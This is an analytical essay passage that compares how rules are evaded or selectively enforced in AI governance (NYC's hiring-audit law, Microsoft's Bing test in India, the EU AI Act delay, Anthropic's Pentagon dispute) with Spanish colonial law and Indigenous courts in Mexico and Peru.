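| Remaining chance of harm | 37% | 27% |
| Auditability | At the minimum | At the minimum |

Making it easier for customers to switch removes about a quarter of the harm, but more than a one-in-four chance remains. The difficulty of switching therefore makes the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause. Even a customer who is free to leave may struggle to find out what went wrong.

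The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real markets. The model covers one vendor at one moment and leaves out reputation and the value of future business. A vendor that needs new customers next year may therefore do more to prevent harm than the model predicts. But its existing customers put less pressure on it if they would find it too hard to leave.

### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so a violation that lasted all year could cost up to 547,500 dollars. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

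For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Only 11 had both. The numbers later rose, but not by much. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a public tracker listed 25 companies with audits, two of which had taken theirs down. Gerchick (2025) collected 44 public audit reports by early November 2024.

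These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, and the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that would not appear in a count of audits.

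An employer whose audit went badly had a strong reason not to post it. Auditors report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could comply by posting a ratio of 0.7, but doing so would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under federal law.

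Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers mostly posted good results, though *Null Compliance* cannot prove it from the published reports alone.

Suppose posting a bad audit raises the chance of a 2-million-dollar discrimination claim by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of posting is then 100,000 dollars. Even the maximum fine for a year-long violation would have a higher expected cost only if the chance of paying it were above 18 per cent.

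The city's enforcement makes such a high chance hard to believe. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed two years of enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". City staff had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Reviewers of posted audits had nothing to check for an employer that posted none.

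The comptroller's auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department responsible. In September 2024 the department had told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. Some applicants may have complained to the hotline and had their calls sent elsewhere, and others probably never knew that software had rejected them.

Each of these failures further reduces the chance of detection. If one violation in ten leads to a call, a quarter of the calls get through, and staff recognise one problem in seventeen, as they did with the posted audits, the chance is one in 680. A fine would then have to be more than 680 times the gain to deter anyone. The one in ten is a guess. The city has since agreed to train its staff and route complaints properly, so the chance should now be higher.

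New York only partly fits the proxy compliance model. In the model, every vendor meets the visible minimum because nobody would buy from one that didn't. But an employer in New York could skip that minimum and keep hiring.

### The Bing test in India

Companies can also gain from breaking a rule if it gets a product to users sooner. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most advanced models before release. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any regulation required them.

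Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later described Microsoft's quiet test in India in 2022 of a new version of the Bing search engine, which some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased model GPT-4. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval for the test, and that the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

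Microsoft's spokesman denied that its chat tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company had earlier told reporters, as quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, that the tests began in late 2020 with "earlier models". But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* reports that Microsoft confirmed using GPT-4 after The New Yorker investigated, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his board about it, according to a book extract summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

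The evidence of launch pressure comes from slightly later, when Microsoft released the new Bing to the public in early 2023. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, would overshadow the new Bing. This evidence does not establish why Microsoft ran the earlier test in India.

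Kokotajlo says that after the safety board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely. If he is right, the board had detected the breach, late and partly by luck, but Microsoft faced no penalty. With F at zero, even certain detection would not have deterred Microsoft. Delaying the launch would have been an obvious penalty and probably an expensive one, but the board that could have recommended it was partly Microsoft's.

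## Does the centre want its own rules obeyed?

If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board knew that Microsoft had broken its rules and still let the wider launch of Bing go ahead. Better information and heavier fines help only if the centre intends to use them. In *We, the King*, Masters describes a common view of the Spanish empire, in which kings issued laws on their own initiative and crafty subjects in the colonies frustrated them. That view rests on the assumption that the Crown wanted its laws obeyed, and historians have since found several reasons to question it.

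### Orders that nobody could follow in full

In his 1960 article, Phelan borrowed a model from Andrew Gunder Frank, who had studied Soviet industry. In Frank's model, superiors give their subordinates several conflicting orders and never make clear which matters most. Each subordinate follows the orders that suit him, or the ones he expects his superiors to check. But he remains answerable for all of them, so his superiors can punish him at any time for neglecting one.

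Suppose the bakery owner tells her manager to throw away the unsold bread every evening and also to bring in an extra 40 euros a day. He can reach the target only by selling old bread, so he sells it, and for two years she praises the takings. If she then falls out with him, she can visit one morning, find yesterday's loaves on the shelf and dismiss him for breaking the rule. She has hardly ever enforced it, but she could have used it to dismiss him at any time in those two years.

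The Crown's orders conflicted in a similar way. Spain's kings justified their rule partly by their duty to convert Indigenous people to Christianity, and converts had a claim to royal protection. But the colonies also had to make money for the settlers, which meant exploiting Indigenous labour. A viceroy had to weigh orders serving both aims against the views of the clergy, the judges and the treasury, and his own hopes of promotion. He also had to guess what his superiors really wanted. In 1596 the viceroy of Peru reported that the theologians and jurists advising him on unclear land reforms were trying to interpret the king's intention. He chose to favour Indigenous communities, so ambiguity did not always help the colonists.

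Phelan concluded that the gap between law and practice was a necessary part of the system. Conflicting orders gave colonial officials a say in policy. Selective enforcement, through inquiries such as the residencia, kept them attentive to what the Council of the Indies wanted.

This argument explains why the Crown could tolerate so much disobedience without losing control. It is also hard to disprove, because Phelan can count any offence as support for it, whether punished (a sign of authority) or unpunished (a sign of flexibility). The empire lasted three centuries with a wide gap between law and practice, but it might have lasted as long with a narrower one. Phelan himself called the essay a trial run and said it offered little new data. And if the system worked, it benefited the Crown and its officials at the expense of the people the labour laws were supposed to protect.

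### "I obey but do not comply"

Officials used the formula "I obey but do not comply" to invoke their legal right to hold back a harmful order and explain themselves to the Council of the Indies. The formula grew out of the Roman law principle that a ruler cannot will an injustice. An official who used it accepted the king's right to command, but took responsibility for postponing the order until the king knew facts that might change his mind. If he used the formula carelessly, he risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison.

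Irigoin and Grafe (2006) point out in *Bargaining for Absolutism* that people in Spain also used the formula against unwelcome royal demands, and that historians agree it was more than empty words. They describe a monarchy that governed largely by bargaining. Subjects who could argue, delay and appeal had less need to rebel, which helped hold the empire together.

Phelan's main example comes from New Spain. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population, which grew most of the colony's food. Meanwhile the number of Spaniards and mestizos was rising, and ranchers were turning much of central Mexico's maize land over to cattle, sheep and goats. Public granaries and price controls failed to keep the cities supplied. The authorities relied on a labour draft, which shared the name repartimiento with the forced sales in Peru, but in the early 1590s it could not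 raise enough workers even for the jobs officials ranked most urgent.

On 24 November 1601, and again on 26 May 1609, the Crown issued decrees that would have drastically cut the work demanded of Indigenous people. It had religious reasons to protect them as recent converts, felt some pity for those dying of hunger, disease and overwork, and needed them as the colony's main workforce. The viceroys and judges in Mexico City saw the merit of these arguments, but they believed that enforcing the decrees would turn the threat of hunger in the cities into famine. They therefore "obeyed but did not comply", acknowledging the Crown's authority without carrying out the decrees.

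They may have been right about the famine, but nobody can check because they never tried the decrees. They were also choosing between two groups of hungry people, and they lived in the same city as one of them. The second decree shows that the Crown still remembered the matter after eight years, though repeating an order took little effort.

Like Viceroy Mendoza's suspension of parts of the New Laws, this was open refusal rather than quiet neglect. But nothing forced the argument to end, so an official could keep objecting and hope that the Council would eventually lose interest.

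### Slavery by licence

Phelan's officials held back protective orders that the Crown had issued. With slavery, the Crown often made the exceptions itself. In the seven decades after the New Laws, the king, the Council of the Indies and senior officials in the colonies authorised the enslavement of at least 15 Indigenous groups in at least ten places. Some licences were for life and others for a fixed number of years. The table gives a selection.

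| Year | People | Who pressed for it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1547 | Caribs, or Kalinago, of other Caribbean islands | Settlers in Puerto Rico | Officials had to verify which island each captive came from |
| 1556 | Lacandón, in Guatemala | The bishop of Chiapas | An exception to the New Laws |
| 1574 | Chichimeca, in northern New Spain | A meeting called by the viceroy | 13 years; children exempt |
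| 1574 | Tocobaga, in Florida | The governor of Florida | 12 years |
| 1580 | Pijao and Páez, in what is now Colombia | The audiencia of Santa Fé | A limited term |
| 1608 | Reche-Mapuche, in Chile | Clergy and colonists | Withdrawn in 1612 |

The bishop who requested the licence of 1556 had succeeded Las Casas, who had campaigned for the New Laws. When the Council approved the request, it insisted that it was not altering or revoking those laws. The ban and the exception were therefore both in force, and a judge in Guatemala could cite whichever he preferred.

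The Crown had something to gain from these licences. From 1573 it no longer paid for expeditions into new territory, so local governments and encomenderos had to pay for frontier wars. The Crown could reward them with captives without spending its own money. The governor of Florida stood to profit directly from the enslavement he requested. Elsewhere, petitioners who complained of attacks also wanted to open a road or reach a mine.

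Each licence made the next easier to request. In 1598 Melchor Calderón, treasurer of the church in Santiago, wrote that if the king had allowed slavery in Brazil, Peru and Mexico, he could allow it in Chile too. In 1607 the Council reviewed a report containing his arguments, and the king approved slavery in Chile the following year.

The New Laws reduced the number of new slaves and also made colonists argue for each exception. The Crown sometimes refused, which it would have had little reason to do if its laws were only for show. In 1569 Philip II refused to let traders sell Indigenous slaves from Brazil in the Caribbean. In 1585 the Council turned down a request for all-out war on the Chichimeca because the complaints behind it seemed imaginary.

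### Law made by petition

Masters found that virtually all royal decrees began as petitions, which helps to explain how the Crown could ban slavery and keep licensing it. Someone who wanted a privilege or a court judgment generally had to go through the local authorities first, but anyone could send a proposal about government straight to the king. A single petition might contain 150 proposals, while the decree answering it was usually a page or two long. Ministers changed the petitioner's wording mainly when their clerks found an earlier ruling in the archive.

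The king believed that God would judge him on how he treated his humblest subjects, and widows and Indigenous leaders reminded him of this when they wrote to him. The same ministers could therefore grant a friar a decree protecting one village and a settler a licence to raid another in the same month, and neither decision had to be part of a plan.

All these historians reject the idea that lawless colonists defeated an all-powerful king, but they disagree about where the exceptions came from. Phelan describes colonial officials resisting orders after they arrived. The slavery licences came before any disobedience, and those granted in Spain carried the king's own authority. Masters describes a Council that mostly waited to hear from its subjects, which makes it harder to say what the Crown wanted. His book covers how people made decrees, not how officials carried them out, so we cannot tell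 from it whether the Council cared about the result.

A largely passive Council could still have preferences. Even if others came up with the idea of enslaving the Pijao, the Council could see the advantage of a war that somebody else would pay for. The evidence fits a Crown that sincerely wanted to protect Indigenous people but seldom put their protection first when food, revenue or a frontier depended on their labour. Colonists often broke the law, but sometimes it already allowed what they wanted to do.

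### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

A modern regulator can also have conflicting aims. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a law postponing them came into force on 27 July, six days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late. The duties for AI inside regulated products were put back a year, to 2 August 2028.

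In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explained that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards providers could use to comply, and that national arrangements for supervision and product assessment were behind schedule. They said these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, but that they did not intend to lower the level of protection.

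EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the ministers' council that approved the law, puts more weight on business. A Cypriot minister, speaking for the presidency, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The statement also cites EU leaders' 2024 call for a "simplification revolution" that would drastically cut companies' paperwork.

There is a good case for the delay, because a company cannot send its product to an assessment body that does not exist yet, and fining it would punish it for somebody else's lateness. But people such as the rejected job applicant have to wait another sixteen months for protection. Before the vote, *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, by the former UNESCO official Ramos, warned that commercial pressure and rivalry between countries were pushing governments into a race to the bottom. Ramos wanted high-risk AI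 to face the same scrutiny as medicines and bridges.

The Commission's first proposal was closer to the stated reason than the final law is. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. The final law has only the fixed dates, so the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready early. This does not prove that lawmakers wanted a longer delay for its own sake, because a fixed date is also easier for businesses to plan for. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had complained that the proposal left them facing a "moving target".

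The lawmakers moved faster on other matters. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, starting in December 2026, and halved the extra time providers had to start marking AI-generated content, from six months to three. These choices suggest they cared more about some harms than others, but a ban on one kind of image probably also needs less preparation than a system for assessing every hiring tool in Europe.

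They also wrote that the Commission should give its AI Office enough staff, money and expertise to enforce the Act, but they did not say how much money. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes costly expertise that governments currently struggle to provide.

The EU's delay partly resembles lawmaking by petition, since the lawmakers cited their consultations with companies and other interested parties as a reason for the changes. Unlike selective enforcement in the Spanish colonies, the delay was public. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. A viceroy had to guess which duties applied and when, but a company can find this out by reading the amended Act.

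### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer's commitment to its own usage policy is hardest to judge when the developer loses nothing by keeping it. In early 2026 the US defence department, the Pentagon, made it expensive for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to keep its policy. The two had signed a 200-million-dollar contract in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

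Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also bar defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

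The Pentagon argues that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). A commander does not want to discover during an operation that a contract forbids the tool he is using. The democratic argument for the "any lawful use" term is that elected lawmakers should decide what the armed forces may do, and a private company should not add its own limits.

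Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. It says the government used the label to punish it for refusing a contract term. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Ramos notes that the Pentagon normally reserves this kind of label for foreign threats. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought another company's model.

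The courts have split over the dispute. The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two places. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argued that the majority's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request (Morse, 2026,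 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic's aims were mixed too, since it had relaxed other terms to win defence work. But its refusal shows that it ranked these two limits above keeping a large customer. It may have acted on principle, or judged that its reputation with staff and other customers was worth more than the contract. Either way, it took the limits seriously. The refusal does not show whether Anthropic could have detected a breach inside the department's systems.

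The department's demand that the limits be removed suggests that it may have expected them to restrain it in practice, since a customer that expects to ignore a rule unnoticed has little reason to demand its removal. It may instead have wanted to establish the same principle with every AI supplier. Most deployers could not have pressed the point so hard. An encomendero who disliked the New Laws could petition against them, evade them or rebel, but he could not bar the Crown from doing business with his neighbours.

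### Telling inability from indifference

If people constantly break a centre's rule and the centre punishes nobody, it may be unable to see the offences or it may not care about them. Either would produce the same record, so an observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so.

The record is more useful when the centre has proof of an offence and can reach the offender. Suppose a centre that cares about the rule acts in four out of five such cases, and an indifferent one acts in one out of five. If we start with even odds that the centre is indifferent, one ignored case raises them to four to one, and a second, unrelated one raises them to sixteen to one. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why two ignored complaints can be better evidence of a centre's priorities than a thousand offences it never heard of. On Kokotajlo's account, the Bing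 test was one case of this kind.

Permission is even better evidence that the centre does not want its rules obeyed. The Council of the Indies might have been unable to stop a slave raid in Guatemala, but inability alone does not explain why it licensed one. It could have reasoned that the raid would happen anyway and that a licence let it set conditions, such as sparing children. That defence is weaker when the Crown gained from the raid, and weaker still when it kept granting licences after seeing the results of earlier ones.

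Sometimes a government can't enforce its rules because of a choice it made earlier. The Crown could not afford to dismiss the corrupt judges who had bought their seats, because it had already spent their money. A government that never funds a regulator can later say truthfully that the regulator isn't ready. An observer therefore has to look at budgets and appointments from the years before a failure, as well as the failure itself.

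The EU's stated reasons for the delay will be easier to assess in December 2027. Lack of preparation will look like the true explanation if the standards and national authorities are ready by then and the high-risk duties begin on time, but not if everything is ready and lawmakers postpone the duties again. A second delay because the authorities were still short of staff would be the hardest to interpret, since the governments that vote on the deadline also decide how many people to hire.

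## Which Spanish remedies worked?

The Crown had mixed aims, but it built institutions that sometimes protected Indigenous people. Whether an institution "worked" depends on whose aims we measure it against. A royal official who pushed the encomenderos aside and kept his province loyal gave the king what he wanted, even if the villagers were no better off. The table ranks the main remedies by how strong the evidence is that they did any good, and gives a test for each.

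| Remedy | What "worked" would mean | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| General Indian Court of Mexico | Villagers won orders against officials and landowners | They did, most often over land and mainly before 1700 |
| A stronger audiencia | Villagers sued more often, and won more, where the court had more judges and support | Probably true, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Corregidores in place of encomenderos | Encomenderos lost control, and villagers suffered less abuse | Encomenderos lost control, but many corregidores became abusers |
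| Residencias | Officials repaid what they had taken, or took less because they feared an inquiry | Some detection and probably some deterrence, with little sign of repayment |
| Limits on inheriting an encomienda | The law brought the encomienda to an end | The law helped, but the fall in population did much of the work |
| Intendants, from the 1780s | Provincial government became less abusive | Unclear |

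### The General Indian Court

In 1592 Viceroy Luis de Velasco set up the General Indian Court in Mexico City to hear cases involving Indigenous people, and it lasted until about 1820. Carrillo's *Woodrow Borah, Justice by Insurance* reviews the historian Woodrow Borah's book on the court. Borah found that it gave Indigenous claimants a cheaper, quicker and simpler procedure than Spanish settlers had. Whole towns, village leaders and individual villagers could complain, and sometimes a priest or a member of the court complained for them. Claimants could also take their case to another court.

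Every Indigenous taxpayer paid half a real a year, a sixteenth of a peso, towards the court and its legal aid. Borah called this insurance, because people paid whether or not they ever went to court. A town with 400 taxpayers would have paid 25 pesos a year, and did not have to raise a lawyer's fee right after somebody had seized its fields. Peru's version cost more, and there too the people who needed protection from colonists had to pay for it themselves. According to Cook, the tribute assessment of the 1570s set aside 2,515 pesos a year from one district in the Colca Valley, Yanque Collaguas, for the legal defenders of its Indigenous people.

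The viceroy made the final decision and also chose many of the provincial governors, so a complaint about a governor could come before the man who had appointed him. Villagers could complain while a governor was still in office, rather than waiting for a residencia at the end of his term, and his successor did not hear the case. The court could use force, impose fines and take back property.

Borah counted the types of case the court heard in August and September 1784. Property disputes made up 43 per cent. Another 38 per cent were other complaints against Spaniards, mostly local officials who had abused their power, and the remaining 19 per cent were between Indigenous people. Carrillo considers this sample the weakest part of the book, because it covers two months of a court that sat for over two centuries.

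A larger sample comes from the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson, who took notes on 1,893 claims from 1589 to 1688. Franco-Vivanco (2021) had these notes transcribed and sorted for *Justice as Checks and Balances*. Officials were the defendants in 36 per cent of the claims and local elites in 15 per cent, but 41 per cent had no defendant that could be classified. Where the type of defendant was known, six in ten claims were against officials. Villagers accused local elites mainly of taking land and of physical mistreatment. When the subject of a claim against officials was clear, it was again most often mistreatment, followed by tax abuses.

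### What it cost to complain

Most of the claims in Simpson's notes date from May to July, and the number dropped in the autumn. Franco-Vivanco links this to the maize harvest, when a farmer who travelled to Mexico City risked losing part of his crop. Communities farther from the capital brought fewer claims. Just over half of the 527 places in the notes appear only once, while 13 per cent appear more than five times. Tlaxcala was the province with the most claims. Its people had fought beside the Spaniards during the conquest and received privileges in return. Communities that already knew how to deal with the government probably found the court easier to use.

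Claimants had to pay translators and bring witnesses, and an appeal could last months or years. Junior and middle-ranking court officers also demanded illegal fees, despite the levy. Claimants dropped many suits, and Borah suggested that they had either settled informally or run out of money. The dropped suits would be evidence that the court worked if landowners settled because they feared it, but evidence that it did not work if villages ran out of money.

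Complaining was also risky, because a villager had to go home and live under the man he had accused. In Peru, village leaders often cooperated with corregidores because they feared losing their own positions. Mexico's court reduced this danger by giving complainants a powerful judge outside the province. But the viceroy's order still had to reach the village, and someone there had to carry it out.

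### When the court protected claimants

Franco-Vivanco assembled about 30,000 claims from the archives. A computer program searched the archive's summaries for key words to identify each claim's subject and whether the court had ruled for the Indigenous side. The main analysis uses about 14,000 claims, comparing those on different subjects within the same province and allowing for changes over time.

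The table shows how many percentage points more likely a claim was to succeed if it concerned a given subject. "Unclear" means the true difference could easily be zero. The last four rows cover the central provinces, where most claims came from.

| Claims compared | Land | Mistreatment | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | +11.3 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| Before 1700 | +18.1 | +5.6 | −9.6 |
| After 1700 | +2.9 | Unclear | Unclear |
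| Indigenous population falling | +25.0 | +8.0 | −4.5 |
| Indigenous population growing | +5.5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strong local elites | +19.0 | Unclear | −4.7 |
| Weak local elites | +7.8 | Unclear | Unclear |

The program found a favourable ruling in only 13 per cent of claims, so an extra 11 points is a large advantage. Villagers were most likely to win when they were defending land, when their numbers were falling, and when local elites were strong, which Franco-Vivanco measures by how many people still lived under encomiendas. They did worse when they asked to pay less tax. *Justice as Checks and Balances* attributes this pattern to the Crown's interests. The Crown didn't want landowners to grow more powerful by taking village fields, or to lose taxpayers because villagers died or fled, but a tax cut cost it money.

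Most of the population decline came before 1700, when encomenderos were also stronger, so the table cannot show exactly how much each condition mattered.

Franco-Vivanco also had students read a random sample of 3,000 documents. They found rulings for the Indigenous side in about 25 per cent of claims, almost twice the program's figure, though they often disagreed with one another about the outcome. If the program missed the same share of favourable rulings in every subject, the real differences between subjects could be larger than the table shows. But if judges used more standard wording in land cases, the program may have detected a larger share of those victories and exaggerated how much better land claims did.

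A favourable ruling also still had to be carried out. To see whether such rulings improved people's lives, Franco-Vivanco looked at population. In provinces where the court had favoured a larger share of claimants in one decade, the population was slightly less likely to shrink in the next. Even going from no favourable rulings to all favourable ones was associated with a drop of only about 6 percentage points in the chance of decline, and the result is statistically weak. Communities that were already coping better may also have been better at winning cases.

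### Mexico against Guadalajara

Franco-Vivanco compares claims within one court, which cannot show what would have happened if that court had been weaker. *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism in Mexico* (Galán 2024) comes closer by comparing villages on either side of the border between two audiencias. The Crown founded the first in Mexico City in 1527 and the second, for the west and north, in 1548. It later moved the second to Guadalajara.

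At the end of the sixteenth century, the audiencia (high court) in Mexico City had eight judges, compared with four in Guadalajara. The viceroy presided over the Mexico City court, which also had more prosecutors and a military escort. In Guadalajara the president was also the local governor, and several judges held local political posts, which gave them closer ties to settlers. A royal inspector complained that the Guadalajara court did not obey decrees on Indigenous affairs because some of its judges "do not wish it". In 1562 that court sent a prosecutor after a criminal near Zacatecas, but the prosecutor searched the mountains for eight months without catching him.

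Galán argues that a stronger royal court did villagers more good than harm. Judges who depended on the king might have helped him take villagers' land. But settlers found it harder to bribe or threaten the judges in Mexico City, and the king had his own reasons to stop settlers from seizing land.

The comparison is useful because the Crown based the border on who had explored and granted out the land, not on how good the land was. Mexico got the territory of Hernán Cortés, and Guadalajara got that of his rival, Nuño de Guzmán. A royal survey of 1548 suggests that villages on the two sides had similar populations and were about equally likely to have mines or encomiendas, although it covers few villages near the border.

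Galán collected 69,966 court records from the two audiencias' archives. Research assistants labelled about a tenth of them by hand, and programs trained on these labels sorted the rest by subject and winner. Galán then matched 12,349 cases to villages within 100 kilometres of the border; 2,367 of these cases involved Indigenous communities. An earlier version, *The Legal Origins of Economic Development in Mexico* (2024), used a somewhat different sample. The table gives the main results from both versions.

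| Mexico side compared with Guadalajara side | February 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous appeals per 1,000 inhabitants, 1561–1821 | 2.0 more | 1.6 more |
| Indigenous chance of winning, as Galán describes it | 81 points higher, mean 47% | 71 points higher, mean 48% |
| Household income in 2000 | About 20% higher | About 25% higher |
| Years of schooling | 0.7 more | 1 more |

The extra appeals were almost all about property, and Galán found no clear difference in contract, criminal or regulatory cases. This helps with one weakness of the study, that each side's records come from a different archive. If Guadalajara's clerks had kept fewer papers, cases of every kind should have been scarcer there. But the archives might still differ in how they describe land disputes.

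The incomes come from a modern census that covers both sides in the same way, so the archives cannot explain that gap. But the census was taken 180 years after the courts ended, which makes it harder to link the gap to them. Galán argues that villagers on the Mexico side kept more of their land and could use their colonial titles to defend it when the Mexican state broke up communal property in the nineteenth century. By 1910 the share of small and medium-sized landholders was 21 percentage points higher there, against an average of 23 per cent. Galán thinks these farmers depended less on local bosses, which led to better schools and helped people to move out of farming. There is some evidence for each step, but other differences across the border could also have contributed.

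We can't tell from *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism* whether the extra judges mattered more than the military escort or the viceroy's presence, because all three changed at the same boundary. Villages on the Mexico side could also use the General Indian Court, while the Guadalajara audiencia handled Indigenous claims from its own territory. Galán was still revising the paper for a journal in March 2026.

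### What does "81 points" mean?

The February version reports that Indigenous litigants on the Mexico side were 81 percentage points more likely to win, against a mean winning rate of 47 per cent. That mean covers both sides of the border, not just the Guadalajara side, so the 81 points cannot be added to it. If the villages were evenly divided between the two sides, winning rates of about 88 per cent on the Mexico side and 7 per cent on the Guadalajara side would produce that average and gap.

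Even that reading is doubtful. The estimate is so imprecise that its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to about 150 percentage points, although two winning rates cannot differ by more than 100. The mean winning rate of 47 per cent is also hard to reconcile with Galán's other figures. Only about 17 per cent of the records contained a ruling, and around 90 per cent of those rulings favoured the Indigenous side. The mean would be much too low if it covered only cases with a ruling, and much too high if it counted every unresolved case as a loss.

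The neighbouring columns of Galán's table count appeals per 1,000 inhabitants. If the column on wins uses the same unit, the result means 0.81 more recorded victories per 1,000 inhabitants, against an average of 0.48. Villages on the Mexico side would then have won more cases partly because they brought more, and a single litigant's chances of winning might have differed much less. On either reading, villages under the stronger court did better. The result stayed positive in Galán's alternative calculations, but it does not support a precise claim about anyone's odds.

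### From encomendero to corregidor

In Peru the Crown tried to protect villagers by putting its own officials, called corregidores, over them. Pedro de la Gasca had let encomenderos keep their grants to end Pizarro's revolt. He later recommended corregidores for the colony's towns and warned that these officials should have no access to land. Governor Lope García de Castro introduced them in the Indigenous provinces in 1565, and the first one in the Colca Valley took office the next year.

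The new corregidor took over tribute and local justice, and an encomendero in the valley soon became, in Cook's words, "little more than a pensioner". He still had investments in land and could use villagers as household workers in the city of Arequipa, but he no longer ran their affairs. This was a success for the Crown. The loyalty of Peru's encomenderos had been in doubt in the 1540s, but Cook judges that the corregidores' loyalty was beyond question.

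It is much harder to call it a success for the villagers. Between 1571 and 1574 the corregidor Lope de Suazo forced 33,000 people in the valley to leave their scattered settlements for 24 new towns, where priests and officials could watch them more easily. Some people in the new town of Yanque had to walk about an hour to reach their old fields across the river. Disease also seems to have spread faster in the towns. Later corregidores diverted tribute and traded illegally.

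The Crown also failed to keep corregidores and encomenderos apart. It banned marriages between their families, but Diego de Treves y Brito, the corregidor of Arequipa who had complained about his debts, improved his finances through such a marriage agreement. The dowry was 30,000 pesos, 25 times the yearly salary of one corregidor in the valley. Diego Peralta Cabeza de Vaca, who tried to send the valley's labourers to his silver mines, held an encomienda elsewhere in Peru while he was corregidor.

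Simpson's notes suggest the same for Mexico. Officials were defendants in 36 per cent of all claims, but in 42 per cent of those from provinces where the encomienda had disappeared. Officials there did not necessarily behave worse, because villagers no longer had encomenderos to complain about. But if direct royal rule had made officials much more honest, we would expect their share to be lower.

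### What the residencias recovered

When Juan de Ulloa Mogollón investigated his predecessor in the Colca Valley in 1584, he had the two Indigenous keyholders open the community's treasure chest in front of witnesses. The account books inside were detailed enough to include 3 pesos for a blank book and 48 pesos returned because someone had overpaid the Indigenous magistrates. An investigator could trace money like this because it had passed through the chest.

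People later accused Ulloa Mogollón himself of making 30,000 pesos, which would have been harder to trace. If he sold tribute llamas at market and paid the treasury only their official value, its books would still balance. Cook reports the accusation but no repayment, so the case shows that a residencia could make a charge public, but not that it recovered the money.

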